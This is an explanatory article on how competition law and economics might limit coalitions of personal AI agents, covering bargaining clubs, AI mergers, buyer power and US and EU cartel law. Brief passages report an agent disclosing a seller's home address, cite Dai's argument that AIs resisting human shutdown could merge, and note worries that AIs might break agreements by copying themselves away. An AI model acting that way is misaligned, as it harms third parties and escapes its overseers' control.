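# Competition rules for coalitions of personal AI agents: size caps, banned commitments, detection and enforcement

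## What are coalitions of personal AI agents, and why would anyone limit them?

A personal AI agent is an AI system that searches, negotiates and contracts on behalf of one person, whom lawyers and economists call its principal. A coalition of personal agents is a set of them that act together, whether they agree to do so, take direction from a common coordinator, or merge into one system. A coalition can often get better terms than its members could get alone, so a large enough one might come to dominate the people outside it. Competition law already restrains companies that fix prices together or merge, and similar rules for agents might cap a coalition's size or ban certain promises among its members. Personal agents already exist, but such rules for them are still hypothetical.

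*The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents for ordinary consumers since mid-2026. More expert users were already sending agents to book restaurants and tennis courts, evaluate health insurance plans and register with new doctors. Meta launched its agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September, promising that it could "open a browser, fill out forms, and negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Two weeks later, Muse ranked first in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT (CBS News, *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*). By late November, 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for that weekend's holiday shopping, according to a National Retail Federation figure in NPR's *What to know before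 using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026). The figure covers AI in general, so it probably includes many people who only asked a chatbot for ideas.

Some retailers, including Amazon, block these agents, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). Amazon also sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser can place orders for its user, and won an order against it. In August a US appeals court threw out that order, reasoning that the user, not the agent, accesses Amazon's computers. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) notes that the underlying case continues. The court's reasoning fits an agent that follows its principal's instructions better than it fits the one described in *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026). There, Muse arranged a sale on Facebook Marketplace and passed on the seller's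 pickup address, and a buyer turned up unexpectedly at the seller's home. If an agent can commit its principal to an unexpected meeting, it could presumably commit the principal to a coalition too.

### Krier's 10,000 residents

In all these reports an agent works for one person at a time. The idea that many people's agents would join forces comes from the economics of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect agents to cut these costs dramatically, but also to create problems such as congestion and prices that are harder to understand. They leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, is more confident and describes AI as already collapsing these costs.

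"Coasean" refers to Ronald Coase, the economist who argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately, without a regulator, if bargaining were cheap and easy, which it rarely is. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity, asks what would happen if AI agents made bargaining cheap and easy. Each person would have a "personal advocate", an agent that learns their wishes over many conversations and then bargains over things nobody would bother to negotiate today. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma might ask diesel trucks for a high fee to enter the street. A delivery truck's agent would compare the fee with the cost of another route, then pay or go round.

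In Krier's example, a multinational company wants to pollute a poor neighbourhood. One resident has little influence over the company, and organising the neighbours takes more than most of them can spare. But if a factory there proposes to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a bargaining coalition "in a nanosecond" and announce: "Our collective price to accept this pollution is X million dollars, non-negotiable." The nanosecond isn't literal, but a few seconds would work just as well. Krier calls the result a digital union that counterbalances concentrated wealth.

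A group of 10,000 people might settle on one price through a bargaining club, which Krier proposes for a similar case where a developer wants to build among reluctant homeowners. Each member privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the entries into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Krier argues that members would do best to be honest, because an inflated figure may prevent a deal, and everyone receives the same clearing price if the deal goes through.

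That argument works only if no member can change the price through the figure they enter. Suppose the factory needs everyone's consent and would pay up to $500 per person, while the most reluctant resident would accept $300. If the highest entry sets the common price, a resident who enters $450 raises every payment by $150, including their own. Residents therefore gain by exaggerating, as long as the factory still accepts the deal. To discourage extravagant demands further, Krier would charge people who habitually overstate a recurring fee on the price they claim, and would make a coalition that vetoes a project compensate the people who lose by the veto. Krier still concedes that better coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage, and leaves the remedy to future designers.

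The case for limits starts from that concession. The mechanism doesn't require the coalition to be poor or its target to be rich. The same 10,000 agents could settle with the factory on condition that it sends its trucks through a hamlet of 200 people who have no agents at all. Until now the difficulty of organising people has limited such projects, and cheap agents would remove that limit. One reader who commented on Krier's essay objected that some of this difficulty is useful, because overcoming it shows how much people care; AI has already made it trivial to send out tailored job applications in bulk, which makes them less informative. By the same logic, the factory learns more about how much residents care when 10,000 of them each give up an evening for a meeting than when it receives 10,000 automatic sign-ups.

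Researchers who are friendly to the technology share some of this unease. *defense-favoured coordination tech*, a set of design sketches for tools that help people coordinate, warns that such tools could also do significant harm, and favours carefully chosen projects over speeding up the whole field. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), which Krier co-wrote, argues that very general AI capabilities might first appear in groups of coordinating agents that individually lack them. Safety tests on individual agents would then miss the danger. The paper proposes letting agents trade inside controlled "sandbox" economies with market rules, audits, reputation systems and oversight.

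### Four forms of coalition

"The residents' agents act together" can describe quite different arrangements.

In a one-off joint bargain, the 10,000 agents agree on a price for this factory's extra emissions, collect the money and disband. Krier calls these "flash coalitions". Members owe each other nothing afterwards, and the coalition has power over only one transaction.

A standing alliance continues after the factory has paid. The same agents negotiate together with the next factory, then with the landlords and the supermarket, and each promises in advance to support the group. Members benefit, partly because [pooled purchases bring bargaining power]. Leaving also becomes harder, since an alliance that handles rent and groceries can make life unpleasant for a resident who drops out over emissions.

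The residents might also coordinate without agreeing to anything, if they all happen to use one provider's agent. The provider's software would receive 10,000 requests for a price on the same emissions and return the same answer to each. Competition lawyers call it a hub-and-spoke arrangement when a common intermediary coordinates parties who have no direct contact. The US Justice Department took a similar view when it sued RealPage, whose software landlords used to set rents. According to Candelon and colleagues, the department treated RealPage as a party to the coordination alongside the landlords. In an arrangement like this, the provider has at least as much power as the residents. Colville worries about this, and points out that Google, Meta and Microsoft can each build their agents on products that people already use every day.

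Finally, in a merger, a single decision-maker replaces the 10,000 agents. It holds their combined resources and pursues some weighted mixture of what the residents wanted. No agent can defect from the group, because the member agents no longer exist.

The factory's managers might not be able to tell these arrangements apart, because in each case they receive one price from 10,000 people. The arrangements differ in how long the coalition lasts, who controls it and whether members can leave. A rule that ignored these differences would treat a neighbourhood petition the same as a monopoly.

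### Would agents merge?

Merging agents is the most speculative of these forms. Its best-known advocate, Wei Dai, compared AIs with companies in *trade or merge?*, a mailing-list post from July 2008 (Dai, 2008). Dai wrote that two corporations that want to cooperate can trade or merge. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcement, and they miss some good deals because each side hides information. If they merge, they avoid some of these problems but take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation pursue their own ends.

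Two AIs could escape the agency costs, in Dai's view, by building a third AI and handing over all their information and assets to it. If U₁ and U₂ are the utility functions of the originals (numerical measures of how well an outcome serves each one's goals), the new AI would maximise

U = w·U₁ + (1 − w)·U₂

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, is whatever the two have bargained for. Each original has to check only once, during construction, that the new AI really will pursue U. Dai concluded that a whole society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a single decision-maker. AIs that could not merge might instead rewrite themselves to share one objective, with a trusted third party to verify the change, though Dai noticed that this process could stall when only two blocs remain and no third party is left.

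A weighted sum gives no resident a veto. The merged agent would accept worse air on the asthmatic child's street whenever the weighted gains elsewhere exceeded the weighted harm there. A member of Krier's bargaining club could at least block the deal by naming a high enough price.

Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, answers the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that people could live safely among far more capable robots so long as the robots kept the peace among themselves by the same law that protected people's property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would need no law among themselves, so there would be little point in preserving ours for that purpose. Dai added that an AI that lets a human shut it down or change it probably could not merge with one that does not. A personal agent that a resident can recall at any moment is therefore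 a poor candidate for a merger.

One common reply is that AIs may have no explicit goals to average. A neural network's aims, if it has any stable ones, may be stored in its weights in a form that nobody can write down. An AI that inspects another's code might then learn as little about its goals as a person learns about a friend's from a brain scan. Defenders of the merging idea answer that AIs could still negotiate and jointly build a successor that embodies a compromise. In their toy version, each player submits the text of a program to a construction service, which builds a machine to run it. Players may then hand their resources to the machine, which cooperates if and only if everyone has handed theirs over. If all the players submit the same program and hand over their resources, none gains by backing out. But this assumes a construction service that everyone trusts, and supplying one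 is a large part of the original problem.

Critics also doubt that AIs would keep agreements, because a program that can copy itself to any computer might break one and disappear, whereas a person's body makes it hard to hide from a court. This objection is weaker for personal agents, since the resident behind the agent still has an address and a bank account. On the whole, the replies make a full merger look distant, but they do much less to weaken Dai's broader claim that AIs will coordinate more easily than people do. One-off bargains, standing alliances and shared providers require only this easier coordination.

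### Cartels, mergers and tacit collusion

Existing competition law offers three ideas for thinking about these coalitions. The first is the cartel, a coalition of parties who would otherwise compete and who agree on prices, terms or whom to deal with. Cartel law forbids such agreements and often punishes them with heavy fines, and in some countries with prison. If the factory needs the consent of all 10,000 residents, they are not really rivals, so they may not count as a cartel, and a joint price may even be lower than the total they would demand if each held out separately. If the factory could choose between two neighbourhoods, the neighbourhoods compete for its money, and an agreement between them on a minimum price looks much more like a cartel.

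Merger control covers companies that combine into one. Authorities review large mergers, usually before they take effect, and can block them or attach conditions if they expect competition to suffer. They have to predict a merger's effects, whereas in a cartel case they examine a past agreement.

Tacit collusion is cartel-like behaviour without any agreement. For example, two petrol station owners on the same road may each learn that the other matches every price cut within the hour. Neither then bothers to cut prices, so drivers pay more although the owners have never spoken. Competition law mostly leaves this alone. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) rejects the argument that AI agents which learn the same habit should therefore be treated the same way. It argues that the law tolerates some tacit collusion among humans only because nobody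 can practically prevent or verify it, and that this reason need not apply to AI agents.

A related kind of harm requires no contact between rivals. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, simulated a market in which a platform ranks products, sellers write the descriptions, and AI shopping agents with known biases choose what to buy. The platform and sellers learned separately to exploit those biases, and together they harmed consumers more than twice as much as independent strategies would have. This evidence comes from a simulation rather than an observed market, but a rule that banned only agreements would not cover this kind of harm.

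Anyone who wants to limit the residents' coalition therefore has to decide whether to limit its membership, its share of purchases or computing power, or the promises that bind its members. They also need a way to detect breaches when agents can strike a deal and dissolve it within seconds. Finally, they have to find someone who can enforce the rule against a coalition of 10,000 members, or ten million, without becoming the most powerful party of all.

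## When does a coalition of agents harm outsiders, and when does it help?

A coalition's members can gain by taking a larger share of what a trade is worth, or by reducing the amount traded so that the price moves in their favour. Economists worry more about the second, because it destroys value as well as redistributing it. Taking a larger share can still hurt people, and the simplest way to see whom it hurts is to trace the money through one bargain.

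### Pooled purchases

Suppose ten people each want one crate of vegetables from the same farm, and each values a crate at $10. Supplying Q crates costs the farm Q²/2 dollars in total, so the first crate costs 50 cents and the tenth costs $9.50. Each person's agent bargains with the farm separately, and the two sides equally split the value their deal adds, assuming all the other deals go through.

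A lone buyer gains little from this. The farm already supplies nine other people, so one more crate costs it $9.50 and the sale creates only 50 cents of net value. The buyer pays $9.75 and gets half of that value, 25 cents.

If five of the buyers bargain as one and the talks fail, the farm grows five crates instead of ten and saves $37.50. The five crates are worth $50 to the group, so a deal adds $12.50. The group's half is $6.25, or $1.25 per member, and the price drops to $8.75 per crate. Each member gains five times as much as a buyer bargaining alone, because the farm can no longer treat each of them as the buyer of its most expensive crate. In this example, each member of a group of k people gains k/4 dollars, which reaches $2.50 when all ten join.

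Buyers gain no advantage from forming a group if every crate costs the farm $5. Each sale then adds $5 of value, and a buyer gains $2.50 whether alone or in a group of any size.

Chipty and Snyder (1999), in *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining*, give the general rule that a merger of buyers strengthens their position if each further sale adds less to the supplier's surplus than the one before (a concave surplus function) and weakens it if each adds more (a convex one). Inderst and Wey (2003), in *Bargaining, Mergers, and Technology Choice in Bilaterally Oligopolistic Industries*, find that buyers' incentives to merge depend on whether their suppliers' unit costs rise or fall.

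Pooling can leave buyers worse off. Suppose a software company must spend $20 to write a program, after which copies cost nothing, and ten people value a copy at $10 each. Suppose also that each deal's gains are split evenly between the company and the buyers. A buyer who bargains alone can count on the other nine to get the program written, so one more copy adds the full $10 and the buyer gains $5. If all ten bargain as one, the program won't be written without them, so their deal has to cover the $20. It adds $100 − $20 = $80, and each buyer gains only $4.

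*Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?* (Normann, Ruffle and Snyder, 2021) tested the theory on 72 people at Royal Holloway, University of London. In each round, three buyers sent bids to one seller, who could accept or reject each bid. One buyer wanted two units and the others wanted one each, and every unit was worth 100 points to its buyer. Large buyers bid 12% less per unit than small ones when the seller's costs rose with output, but almost the same when costs were constant or falling. The theory predicted this pattern but a far larger gap, with large buyers bidding 37.5 points and small ones 60.

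Large discounts also occur outside the laboratory. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu (2016) estimate that big US television distributors such as Comcast pay about 25% less for content than smaller ones. Using US customs data, Alviarez, Fioretti and colleagues (*Two-Sided Market Power in Firm-to-Firm Trade*, 2023) find that prices fall as a buyer takes a larger share of its supplier's output, which they attribute to rising supply costs.

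The farm example leaves out that buyers can usually go to another farm. *Upstream competition and downstream buyer power* notes that most theories assume a single supplier, although the evidence for large buyers' power is strongest where suppliers compete. It suggests that competing suppliers don't know how much they will sell, so a large order changes what they expect each unit to cost. Competition can also work against a large buyer. One household can easily switch supermarkets, but there may be no other chain that can supply a million households without its own costs rising. *Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations* models a case where this dependence on the current supplier outweighs the advantage of size.

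Nobody outside the bargain loses in the farm example. The farm still grows ten crates, and the five people who didn't join still pay $9.75. The farm's profit falls from $47.50 to $42.50, or to $25 if all ten buyers join. Whether that counts as harm depends partly on what the farm would have done with the money. If it would have bought a second field, next year's buyers lose too, including those who never joined.

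### When the members are sellers

Personal agents will also sell things for their principals, such as hours of work, a spare room or consent to pollution. Inderst and Wey find that sellers' incentives to merge depend on whether their goods are substitutes or complements. If a factory needs every resident's consent to pollute, the consents are complements, because each is worthless without the rest.

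*Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980), a working paper from the US Federal Trade Commission, shows that holders of such vetoes can lose by joining forces. Suppose three people can share a dollar only if they all agree on the division. Under a standard bargaining rule, each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one, the dollar is split in half between two parties, and the pair's combined share falls from 67 cents to 50. If the pair are residents and the third party is a factory, the factory gains from the residents' coalition. With 10,000 separate vetoes, the same rule would leave the factory almost nothing, but it would get half if the residents united. The factory would therefore have a reason to pay for the software that unites them.

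Coalitions are more troubling when their members sell substitutes, such as rival sites for the factory or the services of two freelancers. These sellers usually hope to profit by selling less at a higher price. But *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (Salant, Switzer and Reynolds, 1983) finds that sellers who merge can make less profit than they did separately.

They used the linear quantity-setting model, in which each seller chooses how much to sell and the price falls in a straight line as total sales grow. Take ten identical sellers with a unit cost of $10, and let the price be $120 minus $1 for each unit sold. Acting separately, each sells 10 units at $20 and earns $100. If m of them merge into one seller, the market has 11 − m sellers, and each earns (110/(12 − m))² dollars. The merger is profitable only if the merged seller earns more than the 100m dollars its members earned before.

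| Sellers who merge | Price | Profit per member | Profit per outside seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20.00 | – | $100 |
| 5 | $25.71 | $49 | $247 |
| 8 | $37.50 | $95 | $756 |
| 9 | $46.67 | $149 | $1,344 |
| 10 | $65.00 | $303 | – |

At least nine of the ten sellers must merge before the members gain. In a smaller merger, the members cut their sales to raise the price, but the outsiders respond by selling more at that higher price. Even when nine merge, the lone outsider earns nine times as much as each member. *Resolving the Merger Paradox* (Milenković, 2025) works through the general result that a merger in this model is never profitable if its members hold less than 80% of the market.

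The finding that staying out is so profitable, which would make it hard for sellers' coalitions to recruit, depends heavily on its assumptions. Milenković describes later models in which much smaller mergers are profitable, for instance because sellers of differing products set prices instead of quantities. *Cournot Oligopoly Conditions Under Which Any Horizontal Merger is Profitable* keeps the quantity-setting model but finds a demand curve under which any group of sellers gains by merging, even without saving any costs. Freelancers and landlords quote prices, and no two flats are quite alike, so the price-setting version probably fits their agents better. A modest coalition of landlords' agents could then profit from higher rents, and landlords outside it would profit too, both at tenants' expense.

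### Would the largest agent keep growing?

The groups discussed so far had a fixed size. In *Fueling Concentration*, the law professors Agranat and Gal (2025) argue that the group of users an agent serves will not stay the same size, because bargaining power attracts more users. An agent that shops for many consumers can win better terms by withholding their combined purchases or taking them elsewhere. Those terms attract new users and some of its rivals' users, whose purchases increase its bargaining power further. Network scientists call this preferential attachment, because newcomers tend to link to whatever already has the most links. Agranat and Gal expect a few agents to dominate and smaller ones to fall behind even if their technology is just as good.

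Among the farm's customers, a newcomer gains $1.50 by joining a group of five but 75 cents by joining a group of two. Members of the smaller group would also gain by switching, so all ten end up in one group. If crates cost a flat $5, however, buyers have no reason to prefer the larger group. The feedback is only as strong as the advantage of size, and Agranat and Gal mostly assume that advantage exists.

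They give the example of an agent that represents 25% of the buyers who deal with the US retailer Target, and think Target may give in because it would otherwise lose a large part of its sales. But if Target earns the same amount from every customer, losing a quarter of them would cost it no more per customer than losing one, so something else has to make the larger threat more effective. Normann and colleagues list several possible explanations from earlier work, including sellers' dislike of risk and large buyers' ability to start making the product themselves. For shoppers, the reason may be simpler. Target won't negotiate with one person over a small purchase, but an agent with millions of users could at least get a meeting.

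Agranat and Gal also argue that modest shares in several markets add up. Suppose an agent represents 20% of torch buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and 10% of mug buyers. If Target sells all three products and earns equal profits on each, the agent can threaten 15% of the combined profit, compared with about 7% if it bought only torches. A farmer who grows only tomatoes has much less to fear from the agent's mug buyers. Inderst argues in *The Economics of Buyer Power* that a large buyer of many products isn't necessarily stronger, because its strength should depend on the total loss it can inflict on the supplier.

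Online advertising offers a precedent for shared agents. Advertisers bid in Google's auctions to appear beside search terms, and they increasingly do so through a handful of specialised intermediaries. An intermediary that represents two rival advertisers has little reason to bid them up against each other. Decarolis and Rovigatti (2021), in *From mad men to maths men*, studied nearly 40 million of these auctions. They estimate that the average rise in concentration from intermediaries' mergers and acquisitions cut the platform's revenue by about 11%. The clients were businesses rather than households, but the study shows that shared bidding agents can reduce the revenue of a seller as powerful as Google.

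Agranat and Gal warn that the provider of a dominant agent could keep such savings. Once all ten of the farm's customers use the same agent, each gains $2.50, while anyone who leaves alone gets 25 cents. The provider could therefore charge almost $2.25 per crate without making it worthwhile for any customer to leave alone, and customers would then face the agent's market power instead of the farm's.

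### Who loses?

Suppliers are the most obvious losers, but large discounts can also keep out new competitors. Doudchenko and Yurukoglu examine whether the terms that big television distributors obtain keep out new distributors. A start-up with a better personal agent could face the same barrier if an established agent gets its users 25% off their groceries.

Non-members may also pay more. Economists call it a "waterbed effect" when a supplier's price falls for one buyer and rises for the others. *Buyer Power and the "Waterbed Effect"* (Inderst and Valletti, 2008) models shops that compete for the same customers. As one shop grows, its wholesale price falls and those of its competitors rise, which harms consumers under some conditions. Britain's Competition Commission took this possibility seriously in the grocery inquiry it finished in 2008.

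Whether consumers ever lose in this model is now disputed. *When Does the Waterbed Effect Harm Consumers?*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank, argues that Inderst and Valletti's condition for consumer harm can never hold. The larger shop's discount reaches more shoppers than the smaller shop's higher costs do, so shoppers gain overall. The Phoenix Center, another think tank, agrees.

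This defence applies poorly to people without agents, because it relies on shoppers being able to get a discount that someone else negotiated by visiting the larger shop. When agents buy directly for households, a household outside the coalition pays the higher price itself. But households don't compete for customers as shops do, so the waterbed effect may not arise among them. I worry more about things in fixed supply, such as tennis courts or concert tickets, where every booking by a coalition leaves one fewer for everyone else.

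A coalition can also refuse to deal. It earns its discount by threatening to walk away, and occasionally its members will have to carry out the threat. When a group of five and the farm fail to agree, $12.50 of value is lost, compared with 50 cents for a lone buyer. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, explain why breakdowns might become common. People often benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal than they are, and they can set an AI agent's preferences more freely than they can choose a human negotiator's. If both sides send stubborn agents, the agents may destroy the value they were meant to divide.

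Refusals can also harm third parties. The 10,000 residents' agents could threaten to shop elsewhere unless a supermarket chain closes its branch in the hamlet where nobody has an agent. The people there may not have chosen to go without agents. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) expect people to differ in whether they have an agent, how capable it is and how many they can run. They also cite studies in which a sophisticated corporate agent consistently outperformed a weaker consumer agent.

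### Countervailing power

That last finding is also an argument for coalitions, since many of the people who would join one are already dealing with someone much stronger. Candelon, Andres and Manchon describe a test in which 437 volunteers ordered the same groceries through the delivery company Instacart. At one shop in Washington, a dozen eggs cost between $3.99 and $4.79, depending on the buyer. Instacart called its price tests limited and randomised, and soon ended them. The seller could see the whole range of prices, which was hidden from individual shoppers. Agents that shared the prices they were shown would have exposed the difference, without any joint bargaining.

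The economist John Kenneth Galbraith popularised the term "countervailing power" in the 1950s for the idea that organisation on one side of a market can check power on the other. Unions and buying groups are the usual examples, and competition law often makes exceptions for them. Agranat and Gal accept that buyers' agents could offset the power of dominant sellers, but add that antitrust law has long rejected the use of one monopoly to fight another.

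*Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power* (Demirer and Rubens, 2025) analyzes when countervailing power raises output. In its model, a buyer and a seller bargain over a price per unit. If the seller is too strong, the price is high and the buyer purchases too little, so more buyer power lowers the price and raises output. But past a certain point, the price is so low that the seller supplies too little, and further buyer power reduces output. The turning point depends on how steeply the seller's costs rise as output grows and how strongly final customers react to prices.

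They measure buyer power on a scale from 0 to 1 and find that the turning point varies widely by industry. In US construction, output would be highest if employers' power were 0.42, so a union with slightly more power than the employers would be ideal. For Chinese tobacco the figure is 0.92, and a farmers' cooperative would probably reduce output. In the Texas coal market, power plants averaged 0.75, but most were still below their turning point, and the mines' power caused about three-quarters of the distortion. These estimates leave out any effect on investment, and they don't settle whether poor farmers should get more money even if output falls.

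The farm in the earlier example never cut its output, because the parties bargained over whole deals rather than a price per crate. Demirer and Rubens use a similar arrangement, a fixed fee plus a unit price, as their efficient benchmark. Agents that can easily write complicated contracts might use such deals more often than people do. Coalitions would then mostly redistribute value, so who belongs to them would matter more.

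Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, apply the countervailing argument to AI companies. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition pushes its price towards zero, and journalists, researchers and artists struggle to earn a return on producing it. AI makes this worse because it extracts value from public information so efficiently. Vincent, Prewitt and Li fear that most of that value will go to whoever has the most capital. They want trusted intermediaries to represent large groups of producers and negotiate with AI companies over payment, reporting and permitted uses. Regulators would issue "safe harbor" rules to protect these groups from antitrust claims.

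The bargaining logic is the same as in the farm case, with the roles reversed. An AI company that has licensed nine news archives may gain little from a tenth, so each publisher has little bargaining power alone and much more in a group. But the group would also be a coalition of competing sellers formed to raise a price above its competitive level. Vincent and colleagues argue that this is justified, much as patents and copyright deliberately restrict copying, because a price near zero would leave too little new information to sell. They concede in a footnote that collective action by workers could go too far and create an unhealthy "labor cartel", but they don't say at what point. They also suggest that intermediaries could put some data in a commons that everyone except the market leaders may use freely, which would at least spare smaller AI companies from paying for that data.

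### How much does size reveal?

A small coalition can do only limited damage if the people it deals with have other partners. Apart from that, a coalition's size is a poor guide to the harm it does. All ten of the farm's customers can join together without anyone losing a crate. But when nine of the ten sellers in the quantity-setting model join together, they more than double the price and cut sales by over a quarter.

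Even among sellers, coalitions with the same total share can have different effects. *The Competitive Effects of Mergers with Cournot Competition* (Reisinger and Zenger, 2025) shows that, when sellers of unequal size compete by setting quantities, a merger's effect on price depends only on the number of firms and the smaller partner's market share. Standard measures of concentration are therefore often misleading. If a coalition with 39% of sales absorbs one with 1%, prices would rise much less than if two coalitions with 20% each combine, although both mergers produce a 40% share. A small share can also understate a coalition's effect when one agent buys many products from the same retailer.

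A large share is therefore a good reason to examine a coalition but a weak reason to forbid it. An examiner would check whether the coalition reduces the total amount traded, whether non-members can still buy and sell elsewhere on reasonable terms, and whether members can leave without losing access to things they need. A buying group with 60% of a town's households might pass all three tests, while a landlords' group with 15% of the town's flats fails the first.

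## How far does existing competition law reach these coalitions?

Suppose a million households tell their personal agents to buy nothing from a supermarket chain until it cuts its prices by 5%. US antitrust law could apply to this boycott, though no court has ruled on one quite like it. EU competition law almost certainly couldn't, because its cartel rule covers only businesses and bodies that act like them. In both places, authorities would usually find it easier to act against the companies that supply the agents than against the households.

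### Have the households agreed to anything?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US cartel law, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. The antitrust scholar Herb Hovenkamp explains that all three require an agreement between at least two independent actors. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without quite reaching an agreement.

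Households that each accept a pledge such as "I'll stop shopping there if 500,000 others do" have plainly made an agreement, even if they never talk to each other. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), the manager of a Texas cinema business sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose a minimum ticket price on other cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the US Supreme Court inferred a conspiracy without direct evidence that they had discussed it. Each distributor knew that the others had received the invitation and that the plan depended on their cooperation. An agent makes much the same kind of invitation when it tells its user how many neighbours have joined a boycott and asks whether to join too.

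An agreement is harder to find if the households only asked for cheap groceries and the agents joined the boycott on their own initiative. A business is liable for the prices its algorithm sets, because European Commission guidelines quoted in *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, 2026) compare the algorithm to an employee or consultant under the firm's "direction or control". A household has much less control over its agent. It didn't build or test the agent, and may never have opened the settings page. A court would probably hesitate to find that a million people conspired just by accepting the same default.

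Hovenkamp similarly argues that, for companies, liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do. One reader objected that agents told only to maximise profit might talk to each other, learn that price competition is unprofitable, and stop competing. The reader asked whether the law reaches this and whether it should, and neither question is settled.

Tacit collusion between agents that never communicate is usually lawful, as Prompers and colleagues confirm. In *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms*, Schwartz (2026) worries about the simplest pricing programs, which only copy a competitor's price. Because these programs never undercut a high price, they can sustain one without anybody intending it.

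Shopping agents could be just as gullible. If each agent avoids any shop that similar households have recently abandoned, a few thousand cancelled orders could grow into a boycott by a million households without anyone calling for one. Schwartz would require businesses that use pricing algorithms to take care that their programs aren't unreasonably gullible, but it would be much harder to expect that of households.

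Some laws can apply without an agreement, such as Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, which bans unfair methods of competition. The FTC invoked it against Amazon over Project Nessie, a program that allegedly predicted when other shops would follow a price rise, raised Amazon's price, and kept it high if they followed. The FTC puts the extra profit at more than $1 billion, according to Schwartz, and a federal court let the claim proceed in September 2024.

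Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has a broader power. Its *AI and collusion* (2026) explains that the CMA can investigate a whole market and may remedy coordination there without establishing that businesses reached an understanding. The Enterprise Act 2002, which governs these investigations, counts customers' conduct among the features of a market that may harm competition. The CMA could therefore, in principle, examine the households' boycott even if they had agreed to nothing. But because it exists partly to protect consumers, it would need a strong reason to act against shoppers who want lower prices.

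### Does cartel law cover shoppers?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to every "person" who makes a forbidden agreement, and buyers have no general immunity. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), three California refiners had agreed to pay the same price for sugar beets, and the farmers had no other practical market. The Supreme Court held that the Act protects all victims of the practices it forbids, including sellers underpaid by a buyers' cartel.

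A million households that jointly demand a 5% price cut are doing something similar, but the refiners would otherwise have competed for the farmers' beets. Two households rarely compete for a tin of tomatoes, because the shop has plenty, so their agreement usually removes no competition. Scarce goods such as concert tickets can be an exception.

A court might also ask the supermarket why lower prices are bad for consumers. Rogers (2009), in *Consumer Welfare and Group Boycott Law*, points out that requiring proof of consumer harm would seem to overrule a good deal of earlier boycott case law. The Supreme Court has given lower courts little guidance on whether to require it.

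Much depends on which standard the court applies. American courts treat some agreements, above all price-fixing, as illegal "per se", so defendants can't argue that theirs did no harm. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the effects on competition. If a court saw the boycott as price-fixing by buyers, the households could lose without the court considering whether the supermarket's prices were excessive. Each household might in theory owe three times the supermarket's entire loss, since US law trebles antitrust damages and makes every conspirator liable for the full amount.

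In *Rethinking Buy-Side Antitrust "Group Boycotts"* (2026), from the US law firm Orrick, Falls and McGuire argue that the group-boycott doctrine should apply only to boycotts that shield somebody from competition. This rule would benefit the households, since none of them runs a supermarket that the boycott could shield from competition. But it is only a proposal, and the supermarket could still try to sue them for price-fixing.

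American shoppers have organised over prices before, most famously in the meat boycott of April 1973, apparently without facing any antitrust case. Those shoppers could give in and buy meat at any time, whereas agents could keep a pledge without exception. A boycott of the same size by agents would therefore do more damage to supermarkets and give them more reason to sue.

In the EU, the households have a much simpler defence, which is that Article 101 binds only "undertakings". The Court of Justice defines these as entities engaged in an economic activity, whatever their legal form. Offering goods or services on a market is an economic activity. Under the *FENIN* judgments, buying them is one only if the buyer uses the purchase for an economic activity.

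In that case, an association of medical suppliers complained that the public bodies running Spain's health service took an average of 300 days to pay. The EU's General Court ruled against the suppliers in 2003, and the Court of Justice upheld the ruling in 2006. The health service used the supplies to treat patients free of charge. Because that wasn't an economic activity, the service didn't act as an undertaking when it bought the supplies.

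A household that buys food to eat is even more clearly outside the competition rules, and its coalition could grow to ten million members without changing that. The General Court accepted that a buyer of this kind might be a monopsony, the buyers' equivalent of a monopoly, and still remain outside the rules. The supermarket loses as much from a boycott by households that eat its tomatoes as from one by pizzerias that sell them on pizzas, but only the pizzerias' boycott could break cartel law. This is probably the largest gap in European law for anyone who wants to limit coalitions of personal agents.

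The gap closes when people use their agents to sell. Freelancers and landlords offer services on a market, so they are normally undertakings. If landlords' agents agree to raise rents, the agreement is an ordinary cartel under both US and EU law. The companies that provide agents are also undertakings. If the million households used two competing agents, and their providers agreed to stop orders to the supermarket, cartel law would cover the providers in both jurisdictions.

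### Buying groups, unions and protests

Businesses can often buy together lawfully. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors distinguish joint purchasing from buyer cartels, which are nearly always illegal. In joint purchasing, the members negotiate as a group and the supplier knows it. In a buyer cartel, the members agree among themselves what to pay and then approach the supplier separately.

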